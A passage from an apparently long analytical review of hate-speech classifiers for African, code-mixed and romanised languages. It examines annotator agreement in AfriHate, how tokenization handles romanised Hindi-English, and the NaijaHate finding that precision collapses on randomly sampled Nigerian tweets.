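Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82 for a smaller dataset of about 10,000 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish. They searched for tweets using swearwords and words such as "support", "hope" and *gracias*, which tends to produce tweets that are easy to tell apart. Three computer science postgraduates labelled each language, all of them native speakers aged 23 to 29. Agreement on fairly clear cases among three people of similar age and education is little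 evidence of how a 50-year-old in another city would read harder ones.

### What the classifiers learned

Muhammad and colleagues trained several models on these labels. The table shows results for the best one overall, which they trained on all 15 languages together. It gives separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for hateful and neutral tweets.

| Language | Annotators in total | Kappa | Hateful tweets | Abusive tweets | Neutral tweets | F1 on hateful | F1 on neutral |
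|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 0.75 | 343 | 2,336 | 3,965 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 0.65 | 1,177 | 5,238 | 4,184 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | 5 | 0.55 | 3,974 | 7,708 | 9,410 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Somali | 7 | 0.46 | 388 | 1,404 | 2,868 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Yorùbá | 4 | 0.68 | 150 | 2,655 | 2,074 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | 0.61 | 674 | 2,270 | 1,690 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
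| Algerian Arabic | 7 | 0.68 | 162 | 778 | 310 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Twi | 3 | 0.75 | 443 | 3,278 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The paper's class counts show 1,250 tweets for Moroccan Arabic and 4,634 for Algerian Arabic, but its training and test set sizes show the reverse. The two columns of class counts appear to have been swapped, and the table above corrects them. This is consistent with the results, as most models did much worse on Algerian Arabic, which one would expect from the smaller dataset.

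Agreement predicts these scores poorly. Swahili has one of the lowest kappas but the best results, probably because it has by far the most tweets. The number of examples in each class seems to matter more than agreement. Every test set contains at least 100 tweets of each class, which left at most 50 of the 150 hateful Yorùbá tweets for training and tuning, and the classifier hardly learned to recognise hate in Yorùbá.

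Twi has the opposite problem, with 180 neutral tweets against 3,278 abusive ones. Some of the neutral tweets were in the test set, which left at most 80 for training. A model trained only on Twi had an F1 of 0.22 on neutral tweets, against 0.91 on abusive ones. Training on all the languages together raised the neutral F1 to 0.40.

Muhammad and colleagues do not report how many neutral Twi tweets their models flagged, but their scores imply a lower limit. Suppose the test set of 698 tweets contains 100 neutral and 100 hateful tweets, the stated minimum, and 498 abusive ones. The Twi-only model's scores on abusive and hateful tweets imply that it mislabelled at most about 134 of them as neutral. Its F1 of 0.22 on neutral tweets is then possible only if it recognised 29 or fewer of the 100, which means it labelled at least 70% of them as abusive or hateful. The same reasoning gives at least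 40% for the model trained on all the languages.

These false positive rates are very high, but they come from about 100 tweets that native speakers had picked from posts likely to be abusive. The rates might be lower for everyday Twi posts about football or the weather, but this is uncertain because the model saw so few harmless posts in training.

This is hard to see in the overall scores. The best model scores 0.79 for Twi because most tweets in the test set are abusive and the model classifies those well. Its score is 0.64 when the three classes count equally (macro F1). The paper describes its 0.78 average across all languages as macro F1, but the published scores for each class average only about 0.74, so the 0.78 seems to give more weight to the larger classes.

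More text in a language does not necessarily make a classifier much better at it. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) further trained a similar model on 3.56 million unlabelled sentences from X and news sites in 14 African languages before training it on the labels. The average macro F1 on AfriHate rose from 0.65 to 0.70, and the score for Yorùbá rose from 0.53 to 0.78. Twi rose only from 0.47 to 0.48, perhaps partly because the unlabelled text included fewer than 9,000 Twi sentences, compared with more than 670,000 in Hausa. Extra unlabelled text also leaves the labelled examples as imbalanced as before.

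Muhammad and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general language model from 2024 that they did not train on the tweets. With 20 labelled examples in its prompt, it had an F1 of 0.48 on neutral Twi tweets, a little better than either trained model, and 0.53 on hateful Yorùbá tweets, compared with the trained model's 0.12. It did much worse on Hausa. Stronger models have since appeared, and they may well be the better choice for classes with a few dozen examples.

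The team advises against using models built on this data to remove posts automatically, citing the high risk of false positives. They say native or near-native speakers should be involved in the decisions. The Twi result alone would justify this advice, and the *aboki* example suggests that reviewers should also know the region.

### Following rules or recording opinions

When annotators disagree, dataset builders can write better rules, or accept that people see the matter differently and record their opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A company enforcing its policy needs prescriptive labels, because its classifier has to apply one standard to everybody, while someone who wants to know what Nigerians find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger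 and colleagues complain that most datasets don't deliberately follow either approach. Annotators get a short definition and fill the gaps with their own views, and a majority vote then removes their disagreement from the data.

One experiment tested how much the instructions matter. Sixty people in Britain, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 English tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, with only a one-sentence definition.

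| Instructions | Pairs that agreed | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference to how often annotators agreed, but a one-sentence definition made none. People given only the definition seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. The researchers chose tweets on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so agreement on an ordinary mix of tweets would presumably be higher in all three groups, and the gap between them could be smaller.

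The results also illustrate the difference between the kappas. The first group's kappa is 0.20, but with two labels the free-marginal version would be 0.48. That is slightly above AfriHate's figure for Somali, although Röttger and colleagues describe the group's agreement as very low.

Strict guidelines seem the right choice for training a moderation classifier, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most existing datasets should ideally have followed them. It concedes that experts disagree even in criminal law, where definitions are strictest. Rules also don't give annotators knowledge they lack. If a guideline listed *aboki* as an insult, annotators from Kano and Lagos would agree perfectly while mislabelling every friendly use of it. Whoever writes the rule decides whose reading counts, so it is important that people from the affected groups help write it.

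Teams arrive at usable rules by trial and error. When Rahman and colleagues built their English dataset, they split the judgement into smaller steps and made annotators mark the words that justified their decision. In early rounds, annotators labelled many pornographic tweets as hateful and sometimes marked hateful language without marking a target. The team rewrote the guidelines and analysed only the 4,999 tweets labelled under the final version. Making annotators mark the target should help prevent over-flagging, since a crude tweet that attacks nobody has no target to mark.

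To know how a population feels about a tweet, a researcher needs dozens or even hundreds of people to rate it, but AfriHate had three annotators for most of its languages. Individual labels exist for 14 of the 15 languages. *Beyond Majority Voting* uses them to model annotators' different perspectives by clustering people who tend to agree, but in a language with three annotators, a cluster is one or two people.

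It isn't always clear which kind of disagreement a low kappa reflects. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) collects some very low kappas, including 0.13 for Swahili posts in XTREMESPEECH, an earlier dataset of extreme speech. The paper argues that when trained local annotators can't agree whether a passage is derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, the simplest explanation is that their community doesn't draw those distinctions.

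That may be true of some categories, but the same paper reports a Swahili political dataset in which kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.55 over successive labelling rounds. If people can learn to apply a distinction more consistently, it can't be entirely foreign to them. Tiredness also causes disagreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study of sentiment labels in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, tries to separate real ambiguity from disagreement caused by fatigue or scheduling. A single kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes.

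*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* examined 25 single-language portions of datasets and found published agreement scores for only six. At least one of the others had a good reason for not having a score, because reading abuse for weeks harms annotators and having several people label each post multiplies the exposure. This problem is greatest for languages with the fewest available annotators, so their labels are likely to be the least checked.

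### Who the annotators are

Annotators' beliefs can shift their labels in a predictable direction. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured this with two studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but no slurs. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard set that measures racist attitudes.

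Ratings of the anti-Black posts varied strongly with participants' beliefs and less with their race. People who scored higher for racist beliefs found the posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship). People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants gave them 3.59.

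The results for posts in African American English were much weaker. People with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, so beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Black and white participants did not differ reliably in how offensive they found the posts, although Sap and colleagues had predicted a difference.

The second study was closer to how real datasets are made. Its 173 participants rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rating each one. Here the posts in African American English could also contain swearwords or slurs, and conservatives rated them as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap was largest for posts containing a slur that Black speakers often use among themselves in a friendly way. Again, the annotators' race made no measurable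 difference to the ratings of African American English, but only about 35 participants were Black, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

An annotator with strong racist beliefs is more likely to let a racist post through and, to a lesser extent, to flag a harmless post in African American English. Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Google's Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers called this part a pilot study.

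It is harder to say what this implies for Hausa or Tamil, because all the participants were American. The researchers leave attitudes to caste in India for others to study. Annotators elsewhere probably have such leanings too. AfriHate counts attacks on political parties as hate speech, for example, and a party's supporters may be quicker than its opponents to see an attack. But nobody seems to have measured effects of this size in the languages AfriHate covers. Labels also depend on what annotators know about the author, and an earlier experiment by Sap's group found that telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made a difference.

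There is also some evidence that judgments of harm vary by country. Röttger and colleagues cite an eight-country study in which people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is but agreed nearly everywhere that supporting mass murder is very harmful. If that pattern holds within countries, annotators from different regions would agree about explicit threats but disagree about insults, slang and teasing, where over-flagging is most likely.

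Checking this is difficult because so few datasets describe their annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about who the annotators were. Thirty-three give ages and 32 give languages, but only 18 give nationality or any other information about location. Even nationality would not distinguish annotators from Kano and Lagos, since both cities are in Nigeria. AfriHate's released labels include an anonymous code for each annotator, so a researcher can see that one person marks more tweets as abusive than the others, but can't tell from the code alone where that person grew up.

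A direct test would cost little. A team could give the same few hundred Pidgin tweets, including some with *aboki*, to 20 people from Kano and 20 from Lagos, and count how often the two groups' majority labels differ.

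## How models read code-mixed and romanised text

Before a classifier can learn from a labelled post, software must convert the text into numbers. Engineers designed most of that software for text in one language with one standard spelling. A mixed, romanised post therefore tends to lose more information in the conversion than an English one, even when annotators have labelled it carefully.

### One sentence, two spellings

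Someone in Delhi might write "Match ke baad milte hain, don't be late" ("Let's meet after the match, don't be late"), while a friend might write the same message as "match k bad milte h, dont be late". Both are ordinary ways of writing Hindi in Latin letters. The word for "after" has a long vowel, which some people write as *aa* and others as *a*. The second spelling looks exactly like English "bad".

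The first step is cleaning. A program usually puts everything in lower case and strips out punctuation, and sometimes emoji.

Next, a program called a tokenizer cuts the post into pieces from the model's fixed list. The list often has 100,000 to 250,000 word pieces that were frequent in the text the model's builders started from. Common English words usually stay whole. Romanised Hindi words are rarer in that text, so many are split into several pieces. The splits below are illustrative, since each model has its own list.

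| Meaning | First spelling | Pieces | Second spelling | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after | baad | ba + ad | bad | bad |
| meet | milte | mil + te | milte | mil + te |
| are | hain | ha + in | h | h |
| late | late | late | late | late |

The same message has now become two different inputs, and the second contains an English word of criticism that its author never wrote.

The model then replaces each piece with a vector, a list of numbers set during pretraining, when the model learned to predict hidden pieces in a huge amount of unlabelled text. A dozen or so layers of calculation adjust each vector according to the pieces around it, which can recover the intended meaning. If the pretraining text included plenty of romanised Hindi, the vector for *bad* between *k* and *milte* should shift towards "after". Otherwise it may stay close to the English word. The model then produces a single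 vector for the whole post, often 768 numbers long.

The last step turns that vector into a score. In a classifier with two labels,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*v* + *b*)),

where *v* is the post's vector, and training on labelled posts sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose that *w*·*v* + *b* comes to −0.4 for the first spelling and 0.5 for the second. The scores are then 0.40 and 0.62, and a platform with a threshold of 0.60 flags only the friend who left out a letter. (These numbers are invented.) Nobody looking at the 0.62 could tell whether it came from hostility or from spelling.

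### The 2018 Hindi-English tweets

Bohra, Vijay and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text for Hate Speech Detection*, published what they believed was the first such dataset. They searched Twitter for hashtags and keywords about politics, protests and riots, which returned 112,718 tweets from the previous five years. After they removed noisy tweets and those in pure Hindi or pure English, 4,575 remained, about 4%.

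Two annotators, both proficient in Hindi and English, labelled 1,661 of the tweets (36%) as hate speech and 2,914 as normal. Their kappa was 0.982, so they disagreed on only about 38 tweets. This agreement is surprisingly high, given that AfriHate's best languages reached 0.81. The annotators had first studied the same 50 examples, but that seems unlikely to explain it.

The hate label also covers more than hate speech as defined here. One of the paper's examples of hate speech translates as "I hate my manager, I want to kill that guy", which is a threat but doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic.

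Bohra and colleagues' classifiers counted features of each tweet rather than using learned vectors. The features included groups of one to three characters, groups of one to three words, punctuation marks, and 177 hate words the team picked from the dataset. Counting character groups works fairly well when spelling varies. *Hamesha* and *humesha*, two spellings of "always", share three of their five three-letter groups, but a classifier that counts whole words treats them as unrelated.

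With all the features, the best classifier had an accuracy of 71.7%. Character groups alone gave 71.6% and word groups 70.1%. The hate-word list alone gave 64.2%, barely better than the 63.7% from calling every tweet normal. Bohra and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes were harmless tweets flagged as hate.

*Detecting Offensive Tweets in Hindi-English Code-Switched Language* (2018) took an approach closer to current practice, training a neural network on English tweets and then retraining it on mixed ones. Researchers now usually start with a multilingual encoder such as mBERT or XLM-R, pretrained on about 100 languages, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled posts.

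The gains on the 2018 tweets have been modest. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) trained word-counting classifiers and encoders on the same 3,211 tweets and tested them on 686 others. The best encoder had an accuracy of 74%, compared with 67% for a word-counting classifier of the type that did best in 2018.

### Adding Hindi and English examples

A few thousand mixed tweets is not much to learn from, so Mazumder and colleagues added labelled monolingual examples, 2,226 Hindi sentences in Devanagari and 5,500 English ones, with the same proportion of hate as in the mixed tweets. The table shows how the results changed for the model that scored highest after the addition, a version of MuRIL, which is an encoder pretrained on Indian languages. The last column is calculated from the model's precision and recall because the paper does not report false positive rates. The bottom row is a calculation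 for comparison.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 on hateful tweets | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tweets only | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.52 | about 13% |
| Mixed, Hindi and English | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | about 25% |
| None (flag every tweet) | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 100% |

With the extra examples, the model found about 57 more of the 249 hateful test tweets, but it also flagged about 52 more of the 437 harmless ones. F1 rose by 0.11, while the false positive rate roughly doubled. F1 is a weak guide here because a program that flagged every tweet would score 0.53 (bottom row), slightly more than this model did when trained only on mixed tweets.

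Some of the other results are more encouraging for languages without mixed data. XLM-R trained only on Hindi in Devanagari had an F1 of 0.60 on the mixed tweets, while the best model trained only on English reached 0.54. Mazumder and colleagues suggest that Hindi helps more because the mixed tweets are mostly Hindi and the two datasets share a cultural setting. But the result depended heavily on the choice of model, since MuRIL trained on the same Hindi sentences scored only 0.13. A team without mixed tweets to test on would not know whether its model performed as well as XLM-R or as poorly as MuRIL.

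Adding only 200 Hindi and 200 English sentences raised the ordinary version of MuRIL from 0.54 to 0.62, almost as much as adding the full set did. Simpler classifiers did not always benefit. Naive Bayes, which relies on word counts, fell from 0.51 to 0.36 with the full set, presumably because word counts from separate Hindi and English sentences are little help in classifying romanised mixtures.

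The errors the team examined by hand include some harmless posts. One romanised line means "Sometimes it's hatred, sometimes it's the connection of hearts". Models trained only on mixed tweets flagged it, apparently because of the word *nafrat* ("hatred"), and most stopped doing so after the team added the single-language examples. Most models still flagged another harmless tweet, "There's still time. Everyone, mend your ways", whatever they were trained on. Linguists who reviewed the mistakes also questioned some of the labels. The annotators had labelled as hate a tweet complaining that Indians forget everything, including the government's 2016 withdrawal of banknotes, but many of the linguists saw it as criticism, which makes the near-perfect kappa harder to believe.

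A smaller German-English experiment points to the same conclusion. Niederreiter and Gromann (2025), in *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer*, labelled individual words instead of whole posts, so that a model could show which words it flagged. XLM-R labels word pieces, and software then matches those labels to the original words. Using word pieces may help with invented compounds, because the model can recognise a familiar insult inside a new word. All three fine-tuned models in the study caught "Bitchrap", for instance, but missed "Disco-Hoes".

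The test set was 131 sentences from German rap lyrics. The model trained on separate German and English sentences had an F1 of 83, compared with 59 for the one trained on mixed sentences. But the first had about 1,800 training sentences and the second only 250, so the gap may be due more to the amount of data than to mixing. The labels also mark profanity, such as "Holy shit", even when it attacks nobody, so these scores measure how well a model finds swearing, which may be friendly.

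### Where mixed text sits between two languages

These experiments measure only the scores that encoders produce. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examined encoders' internal vectors. They assembled 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari and romanised Hindi-English. If a model represents meaning well, the three versions of a sentence should have similar vectors.

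To test this, they compared the vector of a sentence in one version with those of 11 candidates in another, only one of which was its translation. The model passed if the translation was the closest match. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. They also trained each model on a version of Bohra and colleagues' tweets, then tested it on the original mixed tweets and on the same tweets translated into Devanagari Hindi. The table shows results for XLM-R and two models derived from it by further pretraining on Hindi-English posts. Matching rates are averaged over both directions. F1 scores are for models trained on the mixed version and are averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

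| Model | English–Hindi match | English–mixed match | Hindi–mixed match | F1, mixed tweets | F1, same tweets in Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 57% | 51% | 39% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Further pretrained, Hindi romanised | 21% | 69% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Further pretrained, Hindi also in Devanagari | 84% | 90% | 75% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

In standard XLM-R, mixed sentences are only loosely linked to either language, and the link to Hindi is weaker even though Hindi usually supplies most of the grammar. Some of this gap may come from the data, because many of the Hindi sentences were produced with Google Translate, probably from the English, which would make the Hindi and English versions more alike.

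Further pretraining on romanised posts gave the best score on mixed tweets, 0.73, but left the model with only 0.39 on Devanagari. A program that never flags anything would get the same score. Of the 457 test tweets, 291 are harmless, so calling all of them harmless gives an F1 of 0.78 on that class and 0 on the other, which averages 0.39. The model had apparently stopped flagging anything in Devanagari, so its users would see no wrong flags in that script but would have no protection from hate speech. A team that tested only on romanised posts would have picked this model as the best.

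Pretraining on both scripts prevented most of the loss in performance. Teams that adapt a model to local posts, as Tonneau and colleagues did with Nigerian tweets, therefore need to check whether performance has dropped anywhere, as well as where it has improved.

The researchers also tried to repair the vectors directly by continuing pretraining on the three-way sentences, with a penalty for distance between versions. For each sentence, the penalty is the average of 1 − cos(*u*, *v*) over the three pairs of versions, where *u* and *v* are the vectors for the two versions in a pair and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. For the romanised model, this raised the Devanagari score from 0.39 to 0.66 but lowered the score on mixed tweets from 0.73 to 0.69. For XLM-R, both scores rose. Small differences between the scores are unreliable because a language model translated the test tweets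 into Hindi and English, and the team checked only 30 of them by hand.

*Neither Here Nor There* also measured how much each word contributes to a sentence's vector. In every model, English words contributed much more than Hindi ones. In a harmless post, an English swearword or an English-looking *bad* may therefore outweigh the friendly Hindi around it. The paper does not test this. If it happens, it could also affect guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe, when they read romanised Hindi.

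### IndoHateMix and larger language models

Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025), in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, compared two of the encoders above, mBERT and XLM-R, with larger language models on a new dataset called IndoHateMix. It has 11,725 posts from Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter, collected in December 2023 and January 2024. The team searched for terms such as "Khalistan", "Hamas" and "Election" to find accounts likely to post hate, then worked outwards through their followers. They removed emoji and dropped posts with fewer than 5 or more than 55 words.

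Three annotators labelled 38% of the posts as hate (Fleiss' kappa 0.685) and discussed ambiguous posts until they agreed. Their definition of hate includes attacks over political beliefs, and one of their examples is a post mocking a politician's age and looks. Many of the posts they labelled as hate would count as abusive but not hateful under Meta's definition.

The best model was LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Its F1 after fine-tuning was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for mBERT. The published F1 for XLM-R is 0.33, which looks like a misprint because its precision and recall are both 0.74.

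LLaMA trained on a random 10% of the data also beat mBERT trained on all of it, averaged over five runs. If the 10% came from the training portion, that is about 820 posts. Singh and colleagues kept LLaMA's original parameters fixed and trained about 4 million new ones, compared with the 179 million in mBERT. For a language with under a thousand labelled posts, this is probably the most useful result in the section. However, Hindi-English is fairly well represented online, and LLaMA's advantage may shrink for languages that are not.

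The paper does not give false positive rates, but the published figures allow an estimate. With *p*, *r* and *f* again standing for prevalence, recall and the false positive rate,

accuracy = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), and average recall = (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

If the share of hateful posts, *p*, is 0.38, LLaMA's accuracy of 0.83 and average recall of 0.81 imply that it caught about 73% of hateful posts and flagged about 11% of harmless ones. Google's Perspective API had an accuracy of 0.70 and an average recall of 0.61, which imply about 24% and 2%. Rounding in the published scores could shift each estimate by four or five points. LLaMA, which had the higher F1, therefore caught roughly three times as many hateful posts but also wrongly flagged several times as many harmless ones. Part of that difference comes from the systems' thresholds, and Singh and colleagues chose Perspective's threshold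 of 0.5 arbitrarily.

They discuss some individual errors and conclude that mBERT tends to flag political opinions and jokes, while LLaMA handles sarcasm better. But they picked the examples from cases where mBERT was wrong, so the examples can't show how often either model flags a joke.

### Telugu, Nepali and Wolof

Work on mixtures other than Hindi-English is at an earlier stage. For *Creating and Evaluating Code-Mixed Nepali-English and Telugu-English Datasets*, Pandey, Yadav and colleagues (2025) gathered 5,000 Nepali-English and 2,000 Telugu-English comments by hand from Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. They labelled 53% of the Nepali-English set and 60% of the Telugu-English set as abusive, a category covering anything rude or disrespectful.

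One harmless example begins "Timi le test paper complete garne hoina ra?" ("Aren't you going to complete the test paper?"). An English-trained model can easily recognise the English words, but the nagging, friendly tone comes from the Nepali ones.

Pandey and colleagues' software counted only 80 of the 2,000 Telugu-English comments as mixed. They think it mistook romanised Telugu words for English. They also describe a cleaning step for Telugu that keeps only characters from the Telugu script. Taken literally, this would delete the romanised comments that the dataset was built to provide. They also mention putting Latin letters into lower case, so they may not have applied the rule to these comments, but a step like this can easily erase half of a mixed post without anyone noticing.

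In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to convert 4,492 Telugu-English YouTube comments from Latin letters to Telugu script, then trained their models on the result. This brings the text closer to the Telugu that encoders were pretrained on, and should merge some of the variant spellings. But the tool can choose the wrong word, and the classifier then has no access to what the user typed. In the Delhi example, the tool would have to determine whether *bad* was Hindi or English.

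They also had three annotators mark the words that made each comment hateful, and trained the model to give those words more weight. The extra term in the training objective is

−Σ *R*ᵢ log *a*ᵢ,

where *R*ᵢ is 1 if the annotators marked word *i* and 0 otherwise, and *a*ᵢ is the weight the model gives that word. Rehman and colleagues report that this improved both the classification and the model's explanations. In a harmless comment every *R*ᵢ is 0, so the whole term is 0. The marked words can therefore teach the model which words make a comment hateful, but not why the same word is harmless in a joke.

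Wolof mixed with French is probably harder still. Both languages use Latin letters, so a model can't separate them by script. Mbaye and colleagues note that few people follow the official Wolof spelling, so a tokenizer will have to process many versions of each word. "Thank you" is *jërëjëf* in the official spelling, but people used to French may type *dieuredieuf*. XLM-R was pretrained on about 100 languages, including French but not Wolof, and AfriHate doesn't cover Wolof either. The Hindi-English remedy of adding labelled examples from each language assumes that such examples exist and that the encoder can already represent both languages. Neither assumption is safe for Wolof, so the Hindi-English scores are a poor guide to how well a Wolof-French classifier would perform.

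### What the scores leave out

For nearly every one of these results, the researchers split a single collection at random into training and test sets, so both sets share the same keywords, the same few months or years of politics and often the same users. Wiegand and colleagues' English classifier scored far lower on other datasets than on its own, which suggests that testing this way can greatly inflate a model's score. Singh and colleagues did test across datasets, and LLaMA kept its lead over mBERT, but the other two datasets were in English.

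The scores also pool posts that differ in ways likely to affect errors, such as the degree of mixing. Researchers often measure this with the code-mixing index,

CMI = 100 × (1 − *m* / *N*),

where *N* is the number of words that belong to some language and *m* is the number in the most common one. "Match ke baad milte hain, don't be late" has four Hindi words and four English ones, so its index is 50, the maximum for two languages. If software takes *bad* for English in the friend's version, the index drops to 37.5, and if it takes every word in Latin letters for English, as seems to have happened with the Telugu comments, it drops to 0. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro had two students label the words by hand and found an average of 39 in their test tweets, but they did not report whether heavily mixed harmless tweets were flagged more often than lightly mixed ones.

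*Neither Here Nor There* reports F1 scores separately for each script, but F1 combines wrong flags with missed hate. None of the Hindi-English experiments reports a false positive rate for banter, and the test sets probably contain too little banter to measure one reliably. If 20 of the 437 harmless tweets in the 2024 test were teasing between friends, one extra mistake would change the rate for teasing by five percentage points. Posts found through keywords about riots and elections may include fewer than 20 such tweets.

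The high share of hate in these datasets also raises the models' precision. If the MuRIL model trained on code-mixed, Hindi and English examples kept its recall of 66% and false positive rate of 25% on a stream where 2% of posts are hateful, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. None of these papers reports how the models would perform on ordinary posts at a stricter threshold.

Mazumder, Kumar and Patro acknowledge that hate in one language may be "banter between friends" in a code-mixed conversation, and that their models cannot handle such cases.

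## Performance on ordinary tweets: the Nigerian measurement

More than a third of the posts in the previous section's Hindi-English datasets were hateful, a far higher share than in real social media streams. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 35,976 Nigerian tweets, most of them picked at random. The best classifiers they tested scored between 83% and 90% on tweets selected because they were likely to be hateful, but the same classifiers scored about 34% on the random tweets.

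### Four samples and four annotators

The team used two samples for training and two for testing.

| Sample | How the team chose the tweets | Tweets | Hateful | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Searched for insults and names of communities | 1,607 | 33% | Training |
| Model-guided | Took tweets that a classifier scored highly, over 25 rounds | 2,405 | about 25% | Training |
| Top-scored | Took 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten classifiers | 1,965 | 50% | Testing |
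| Random | Drew tweets at random | 29,999 | 0.16% | Testing |

For the keyword sample, the team paired each hate word with each community name and took up to four tweets containing each pair. They also took 50 random tweets mentioning each community, so that a classifier would not learn to treat the word "Igbo" or "Muslim" alone as a sign of hate.

The list of hate words includes *aboki*, with a note that it may be derogatory when someone who isn't Hausa uses it. It also includes *mallam* ("teacher"), a term of respect in the north that some southerners use to mock northerners. A tweet like "Thank you, aboki" names no community, so the pairing rule would usually have kept it out of the keyword sample.

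The team built the model-guided sample by active learning, starting from a classifier trained on the keyword tweets. In each round they labelled 100 tweets from the highest-scoring tenth of 100 million other tweets. Of the hateful tweets in this sample, 72.5% contained none of the listed keywords, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample.

The four annotators were a Hausa man, a Hausa-Fulani woman, an Igbo man and a Yoruba woman. Three of them labelled each tweet, so every tweet had at least one annotator from a northern ethnic group and one from a southern group. This is an improvement on three annotators from one city, but the majority label can still depend on who was left out, for example if the two southerners read *aboki* as an insult and the two northerners didn't.

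All three annotators agreed on 90% of tweets. Their guidelines required them to label an ambiguous use of an insulting word as offensive if they could imagine someone taking offence. That rule should raise the number of harmless tweets labelled offensive, but it doesn't apply to the hateful label, which the main results use.

### Average precision

Precision and recall depend on the threshold, so Tonneau and colleagues compared classifiers by average precision, which covers all thresholds at once. To calculate it, sort the tweets from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list. At each hateful tweet, work out what share of the tweets so far are hateful, then average those shares. If there are *H* hateful tweets and the *i*-th one is at position *r*ᵢ in the list,

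average precision = (1/*H*) × the sum of *i*/*r*ᵢ over all the hateful tweets.

If a list of ten tweets has hateful ones at positions 1, 3 and 6, the shares of hateful tweets down to those positions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is their mean, 0.72. A classifier that ranked every hateful tweet above the others would score 100%. One that sorted tweets at random would score about the share of hateful tweets in the sample, which is 50% for the top-scored sample and 0.16% for the random one.

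### From 90% to 34%

The table shows average precision, in percent, for a selection of the classifiers. For the "held-out" column, the team set aside a tenth of the training data for testing and averaged the scores over ten splits. The three classifiers trained on other datasets were tested on held-out tweets from those datasets, so the first three figures in that column are not comparable with the rest.

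| Classifier | Labelled examples it learned from | Held-out tweets | Top-scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | HateXplain (US English posts) | 84.2 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T | HSCodeMix (Nigerian protest and election tweets) | 70.5 | 63.7 | 1.9 |
| XLM-T | HERDPhobia (Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | – | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| Perspective API | Google's own, not public | – | 60.2 | 4.3 |
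| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| AfroXLM-R | NaijaHate | 79.7 | 86.1 | 24.7 |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |

Every classifier did far worse on random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual way of testing greatly overestimates how well classifiers work in practice.

Precision drops as hate becomes rarer, even if a classifier's error rates stay the same, and this explains much of the fall from 89% to 34%. The fall therefore does not mean that the classifier got worse at telling hateful tweets from others. A precision of 34% is still about 200 times better than chance.

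But the random tweets also contain a different kind of hate. About 94% of the hateful ones had none of the team's keywords, so a classifier that relies on familiar insults has fewer cues for detecting them. The harmless tweets, though, are mostly easy to classify because they rarely use the words that appear in hateful posts. The published scores don't separate these effects. The lower score is the relevant one for a platform that has to moderate real tweets, whatever the cause.

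No threshold gave the classifier adapted to Nigerian tweets both precision and recall above 50% on the random sample, and its best F1 was 0.395.

### What 49 hateful tweets can tell us

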